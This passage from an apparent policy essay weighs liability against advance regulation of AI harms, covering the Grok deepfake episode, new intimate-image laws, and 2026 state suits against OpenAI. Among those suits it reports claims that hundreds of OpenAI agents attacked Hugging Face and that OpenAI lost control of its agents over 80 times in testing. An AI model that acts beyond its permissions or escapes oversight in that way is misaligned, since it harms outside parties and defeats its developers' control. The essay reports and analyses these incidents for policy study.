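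The most useful way to judge marginal risk is to compare Grok with what came before. According to Conger and colleagues, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than a picture, and many of Grok's images were milder, so the ratio of Grok's total to the forum's exaggerates the difference in harm. Still, the forum accumulated its videos over years, while Grok produced its images in nine days. Fontana and colleagues attribute much of the change to convenience, since making an image and publishing it used to be separate steps that each took some effort.

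The episode also complicates the 2024 assessment, which rated open-weight models as riskier partly because the developers of closed models can enforce limits. The largest published burst of such images came from a system that xAI ran itself. Consistent with that reasoning, xAI could restrict the feature within days, but it had released it without adequate limits. Comparing the risks of open and closed models therefore depends on whether closed developers use the control they have.

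### What the older statutes missed

Supporters of new rules say that laws written for leaked photographs do not cover fabricated ones. The statutes support this claim for images of adults, though the gap had little to do with AI. Britain's Criminal Justice and Courts Act of 2015 made it an offence in England and Wales to disclose a private sexual photograph with intent to cause distress. Section 35 excluded pictures that were private or sexual only because somebody had altered them or combined them with others. Someone who put a colleague's face on a stranger's body therefore did not commit this offence, whether they used AI or a photo editor.

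California's law had a similar gap for a different reason. Legislators had in mind former partners who share private images, so the law applied to images that the people involved had agreed or understood should remain private. No such understanding exists for an image that a stranger fabricates. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that 48 American states had passed some form of law on intimate image abuse by 2023, but that total does not show how many of the laws covered fabricated images.

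Legislatures could close the gap without mentioning AI. Virginia extended its law to fabricated images in 2019, and California did so in 2024. Since January 2024, a new offence of sharing intimate images in England and Wales has covered any picture that looks like a photograph, including one made by computer graphics "or in any other way".

British law on sexual imagery of children had no such gap. Since 1994 it has treated a computer-made image that looks like a photograph the same as a photograph, so AI-generated material was already illegal to make, possess and distribute, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. In the United States, police have arrested several people for using Grok to make such material, in some cases after X reported them, according to Techdirt posts by Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn. People have also sued xAI.

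When the Grok episode began, sharing a fake sexual image of an adult was already a crime in England and Wales, but making one was not. Parliament had passed an offence of creating such images in the summer of 2025, but the government had not yet brought it into force. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, critics accused ministers of delaying, and the controversy over Grok prompted them to act.

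The Grok counts therefore affected the timing of the rules more than the reasons for them. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justify its new ban on the grounds that these systems cause severe harm, "enable abuse at scale" and have spread widely. They give no measure of uplift and no baseline. That is defensible, because a victim of manual photo editing deserves the same protection and the gap in the law would need closing even if AI added nothing. Uplift matters more for rules on the tools themselves, since it helps explain why a legislature would go beyond punishing the people who use them.

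### The rules now in force

| Measure | What it does | Applies from | Any altered image, or AI only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, offence | punishes publishing real or fake intimate images without consent, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult | May 2025 | any technology, if the fake looks authentic |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | makes platforms remove a reported image and identical copies within 48 hours | May 2026 | any, as above |
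| England and Wales, creating and requesting | punishes making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking for one | early 2026 | any image that looks like a photograph |
| England and Wales, tools | punishes making or supplying a tool for creating such images, with up to three years in prison | 29 June 2026 | any program or service |
| EU directive of 2024 on violence against women | requires member states to punish sharing manipulated sexual material that is likely to cause serious harm | by June 2027 | any |
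| EU AI Act ban | forbids supplying or using certain AI systems that make NCII or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | AI only |

Only the last of these is strictly an AI-specific rule. The British offence on tools is aimed at AI apps, but the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* refers to a "thing", which includes any program, electronic information or service. A supplier commits the offence if a reasonable person would consider the thing to be for making fake intimate images. A supplier who took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the depicted person's consent has a defence. The government had announced this ban in its strategy on violence against women and girls, and put it into the bill after a peer proposed an amendment (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*).

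The same Act creates a separate offence for tools that generate child sexual abuse material, which also covers possession and carries up to five years in prison, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) adds that British platforms must remove NCII within 48 hours of a valid report, and that the government can set up a shared list of known images so that platforms can recognise them.

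The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the EU ban in March 2026 to the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, and the European Parliament proposed an equivalent, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban applies to suppliers whose system is intended to make this material. It also applies where such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant modification of the system, and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the rule only by using a system to make such material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

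The condition about significant modification matters for open-weight models. If someone else retrains a model to imitate a particular woman, the original developer is probably not responsible, but whoever supplies the adapted version may be. This is close to the crackdown on tailored models that Kapoor and colleagues recommended in 2024.

Many of the Grok images that alarmed people in January fall outside these rules. The American Act and the EU ban cover exposed intimate parts and sexual acts, so they usually do not cover a fake picture of someone in swimwear. The British definition is wider and includes a person shown only in underwear. Nobody has published how many of Grok's images would meet each definition.

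There is little evidence on whether such rules work. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three websites that host synthetic sexual images, from November 2024 to September 2025. In late April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and within a week the best-known website for such images closed. The researchers used activity in the sites' other pornographic sections to estimate what would have happened without these events. Posts and requests for synthetic images rose on all three sites and did not fall below that estimate.

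The two events came too close together to separate their effects, and part of the increase probably came from users of the closed website looking for a replacement. The study shows that announcing a criminal law did not deter these users, but it provides no evidence about the 48-hour removal rule because the study period ended before platforms had to comply. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that rule, sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. It also asks victims to report platforms that miss the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

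### Free expression and over-removal

Critics of the removal duty fear that platforms will delete lawful material. The Act can penalize a platform that leaves up a genuine case for more than 48 hours, but it protects one that removes a lawful image in good faith. The person who posted the image has no formal way under the Act to contest a false complaint. A cautious company will therefore delete almost anything reported to it, which might include news photographs, or consensual adult work that a rival or former partner wants gone. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he intended to use the Act himself.

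Supporters answer that a request must come from the person depicted or their representative, with a signature and a good-faith statement, and that the category is narrow. They can also point out that voluntary systems worked badly. Fontana and colleagues describe an audit of X in which reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such images led to fast removals. Copyright usually belongs to the photographer, so it is little help to someone whose photograph a stranger has altered. Over-removal is a real risk, but an appeal procedure would reduce it without giving up the deadline.

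The offences themselves also face a free-expression objection. American courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images largely because those laws protect privacy, as the Illinois Supreme Court did in 2019. A fabricated image reveals nothing private, so a government has to rely on other harms, such as humiliation, harassment and the loss of control over one's likeness. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made sexual images of imaginary children, but it left in place a separate rule on images altered to depict real children. That suggests a law limited to realistic images of identifiable people is more likely to survive, and both Congress and the EU chose that approach.

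Rules on tools are the hardest to draft, because the same software has lawful uses. Masnick, who writes about technology law on Techdirt, condemns "nudification" apps but thinks Minnesota's ban on the technology is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. In July 2026, xAI sued to block the ban. The European Union's ban tries to meet the same objection by exempting cartoons, medical uses, clothing try-on apps that expose nothing intimate, and anything the depicted person has explicitly agreed to. It also lets developers build the underlying capability if they don't release it without safeguards.

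These limits answer most of the objection about scope. But developers still have to work out what "reasonable and adequate" safeguards are, and a small company may block harmless pictures of bodies to be safe. The British defence has a similar effect, because a supplier facing prison has to prove that it took all reasonable steps.

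## Whether punishing harm after the fact is enough

Evidence that AI adds risk does not show which rule would reduce it. Suppose AI adds $50 million a year to the losses from one kind of fraud. A new check that costs banks $5 million a year would stop nearly all of the extra fraud, while a chatbot filter that costs developers $20 million would stop a tenth of it. The filter would prevent only $5 million of losses, so it would not be worth its cost even though AI adds a lot of harm. Now suppose AI adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The added expected loss is only $10 million a year, but a $1 million test by developers that halved it would be worth its cost.

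A legislature therefore also needs to know whether the prospect of punishment or a lawsuit already gives people enough reason to prevent the harm, and who can best prevent it.

### Shavell's four considerations

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of controlling the risk of accidents: tort liability, where whoever causes harm pays the victim afterwards, and safety regulation, where an authority sets requirements beforehand. He identified four considerations that determine which works better.

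1. Knowledge. A company usually knows more than an official about how dangerous its activity is and what a precaution would cost. If it has to pay for any harm, it has a reason to use that knowledge. A regulator who knows less will ask too much of some companies and too little of others. The regulator may know more where judging the risk takes research that no single company has a reason to pay for.
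2. Ability to pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a one-in-10,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose no more than $100 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million a year, a hundredth of the harm.
3. The chance of a lawsuit. Victims may not know who hurt them, or each may have lost too little to sue. If the developer in the example had an even chance of escaping suit, its expected liability would fall to $5 million.
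4. Administrative cost. If 200 companies each need a $500,000 inspection every year, regulation costs $100 million. If two of them cause harm and each trial costs $5 million, liability costs $10 million.

In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell argues that a court can examine a company's conduct more closely than an inspector who has to visit every company, because the court does so only after harm occurs. This advantage shrinks when there are few companies to inspect, and only a few developers build the most capable AI models.

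Knowledge and administrative cost generally favour liability, while inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit favour regulation. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical tort, but that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), he found that using both is generally best. The regulator can then set a lower requirement than it would need without liability, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the most dangerous companies to exceed it. This finding supports Amodei, who wants both, over Sacks, who would rely on product liability.

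Shavell was writing about accidents, so his analysis fits developers better than criminals. A swindler intends the harm, and a state can imprison one who cannot pay. A developer does not want its model to help a swindler, but it decides how much to spend on preventing that.

### Four wrongdoers

A person who anonymously makes a sexual image of a classmate knows better than any agency that the classmate did not consent. But that person may have no money, and money would not undo the humiliation. Many victims cannot find out who made the image, and suing over each one would cost far more than requesting its removal. The new offences are useful when the police can identify someone. Otherwise, victims depend on platforms and suppliers of image tools, which can be found and have assets.

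A fraudster abroad is hard to reach and has usually moved the money by the time the victim complains. Britain requires banks to reimburse most people tricked into paying. This is still payment after the fact, but banks can afford it, are easy for victims to find, and know more about suspicious transfers than legislators do. Liability can therefore work well against fraud if the law places it on someone other than the fraudster.

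A government that employs hackers could pay for the damage they cause but will not, and the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 shields it from most lawsuits in American courts. Criminal charges achieve little more. In 2021, for example, US prosecutors charged three North Korean military hackers but could not arrest them. Tracing an intrusion to a government is also slow and expensive. Protection therefore has to come mostly from software makers, network owners and the AI companies whose models the hackers use. A rule on AI developers would still not constrain a state that trains its own models or downloads someone else's.

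Nobody could compensate for a large biological attack. Righetti's central estimates imply roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, and an attacker who expects to die has little to fear from a court. Criminal law can reduce the problem by punishing preparation, but only if the police learn of it. Government specialists may also know more about these weapons than an AI company does, partly because some of the knowledge is secret. Few companies build the most capable models, so checking those models beforehand costs little compared with the harm. Bioweapons are the only one of the four fields where all of Shavell's considerations favour rules that apply in advance.

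### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For deliberate harm, that is nearly always the user, who only has to refrain. When the law can't reach the user, the practical question is which of the people it can reach could prevent the harm most cheaply.

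For intimate images, the party best placed to act is often the platform. It already stores the picture and can remove identical copies at once, without knowing who made the image or with what tool. In the Grok episode, xAI was both platform and developer. When someone adapts an open-weight model to depict a particular woman, the original developer can do little, so the next party best placed to act is the site that distributes the adapted version.

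The bank is usually best placed to stop fraud because it sees the amount, the account and the customer's history, while an AI developer sees at most the messages. Banks are less effective when the victim is determined to pay, as in a romance scam. In those cases, a warning from the dating site or phone company may come earlier and cost less.

Suppliers of materials are well placed to prevent biological attacks because they can refuse an order. An AI developer's filter works earlier, before an order exists. Legal duties on both can complement each other. If each safeguard stopped 90% of attempts and they failed independently, only 1% would get past both. For a harm as large as an epidemic, it may be worth paying for the second-cheapest precaution as well as the cheapest.

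More parties share the job of preventing harm from hacking. Software makers can repair a flaw once for all their customers, but each customer has to install the repair. The developer of a closed model can suspend an account used to attack networks, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

When an AI system causes damage, its developer is plainly the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. A hospital cannot know that an AI company is about to run a risky experiment, let alone prevent it, while the company can isolate the test and monitor it. The California Attorney General's Office makes this argument in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state says that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe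 experiments.

### Old law against developers in 2026

California's suit is one of several that test whether existing law already reaches developers. None of them relies on a statute written for AI.

| Government | Existing law | What it seeks or investigates | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | trade practices act, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance | penalties, damages, surrender of profits and court orders | sued in June; back in state court since September |
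| Alabama | Deceptive Trade Practices Act | whether OpenAI broke consumer law | subpoena in August |
| At least eight other states | consumer protection laws | claims that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, and that OpenAI's agents hacked others | sued in October |
| California | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance | penalties and orders to stop and repair the danger | sued in November |
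| Federal Trade Commission | its general consumer protection powers | records and testimony from Anthropic and OpenAI | investigation continuing |

Florida's case has gone furthest. The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally on 1 June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten claims and describes the two for product liability as the most consequential. If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, Florida may be able to win a strict liability claim without proving that OpenAI was careless.

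So far the court has decided only where to hear the case. In September a federal judge returned it to state court because federal law does not completely displace the state's claims, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that on 28 September the state asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT.

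In the October suits, the states allege under their consumer protection laws that OpenAI misled people into believing that it tested ChatGPT adequately, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children and is reviewing its misaligned models. The allegations may all concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, though the states doubt that this version is safer.

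California is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face in July. In its complaint, the state says that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim. The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

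The Federal Trade Commission is at an earlier stage. In October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, in what CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes as a consumer protection inquiry. The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A subpoena does not accuse a company of breaking the law, and the agency may close the inquiry without suing anyone.

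These cases show that existing law lets a government take a developer to court, which critics of the existing-law view do not always acknowledge. But no court appears to have decided whether any of these laws makes a developer liable for what its model did, so the cases do not yet show that a government can win.

The legal theories also have gaps. A deception claim depends on what the company told the public, so a developer that promised careful testing and failed to do it is easier to sue than one that promised nothing. Deception law alone therefore gives companies a reason to say less about safety. Claims of unfairness, negligence and nuisance do not require a broken promise, but courts have disagreed about whether public nuisance covers makers of products. The Oklahoma Supreme Court rejected that theory in an opioid case in 2021. A California appeals court accepted it against makers of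 lead paint in 2017, in a case that began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019.

Most of the allegations also don't concern uplift. In the Hugging Face attack no criminal was using the model, and many of the claims about ChatGPT concern harm to its own users. A private lawsuit comes closer to misuse. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband, and that she is asking a federal court to reject a free-speech defence for OpenAI. Even if the court rejects it, she would normally have to show that OpenAI's conduct helped to cause the death. OpenAI could answer that the gunman would have found the same information elsewhere, and a jury would then face the same dispute over baselines.

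The states are trying to prevent harm as well as punish it after the fact. Florida wants a judge to stop the building of new models until independent guardrails exist, and California wants an order against risky testing. Alabama's attorney general joined a coalition letter demanding that OpenAI halt the tests behind the July attack until it could show that it would run them responsibly, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Such court orders would in effect be rules on AI development, but they would come from a judge without technical staff and would bind only OpenAI.

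In practice, a settlement could reach beyond the company that signs it. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and add protections for children, and then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. But competitors can decline, whereas a statute would apply to all of them from the same day.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, compared OpenAI's duty with that of a company that makes "a car or a toy". The comparison supports applying ordinary law to AI, but not relying on lawsuits alone. American carmakers have had to meet federal safety standards since the late 1960s, and since 2008 toymakers have needed independent testing before they sell their toys. Both can also be sued when someone gets hurt.

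California's subpoenas to OpenAI bear on Shavell's point about knowledge. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI supplied mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the state's account is accurate, its lawyers had to sue over an activity they could not properly examine. A duty to report incidents would have given them the information without a lawsuit, and California's SB 53 already requires some reports.

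### Honest users and regulators who know less

The main drawback of a rule that applies in advance is that it also restricts people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests about biology, 100 of them from people planning harm. A filter that blocks 90% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the innocent ones stops 90 dangerous requests and about 100,000 innocent ones, or more than 1,000 innocent requests for each dangerous one. Blocking that many may be justified to prevent an epidemic, but it would be absurd to prevent a petty scam, particularly if a bank could stop the payment.

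Liability can also burden honest users, because a developer that fears lawsuits may block the same questions, and may block more of them if it cannot predict what a jury will punish. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that courts make errors, and that unpredictable verdicts discourage companies from entering a market or trying something new. A clear standard set in advance can therefore encourage useful activity.

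The objection that regulators know less than companies is harder to answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can certify an AI model as safe by testing it before release. A car that survives a crash at 100 km/h should survive one at a lower speed, because engineers understand the physics. No comparable theory predicts how a language model will behave in situations that weren't tested.

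Researchers gave 11 models 160 requests that a safe model should refuse, each in 20 versions with the same meaning, and collected 35,200 answers. For most models the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between versions, and for one by as much as 20. The models were small and available by 2025, and another language model graded the answers, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. Their argument that a passing score can give false assurance still holds. They would instead require human oversight for high-risk uses and clear warnings for the rest.

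Testing is still useful despite their result, because a test can reveal a danger even if it cannot prove safety. When OpenAI's models broke into AISI's hardest range, they showed they could do it, however they might have behaved on another day. This is a reason for a legislature to require tests and act on bad results, without treating a good result as a licence. OpenAI underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face, which weakens the case for leaving everything to companies.

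One compromise is to have the company choose its precautions and a court review them. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, required large developers to publish a safety plan and take "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster. Salib points out that the companies, not officials, would decide which safeguards interfered least with their work. The state could seek penalties of $10 million to $30 million, and private parties could not sue. The largest penalty is 3% of the $1 billion loss that counted as a disaster under the bill, but the state could seek it before anyone was harmed, when the developer could still pay.

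That flexibility makes it uncertain what "appropriate" means. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that complying with a safety standard should sometimes reduce a company's liability and sometimes remove it. Amodei opposes such a shield for AI developers, and Shavell's model gives a reason to agree with him while regulators know so little. A company that complied with a weak standard and could no longer lose a lawsuit would have no legal reason to fix a danger that only its own staff had noticed.
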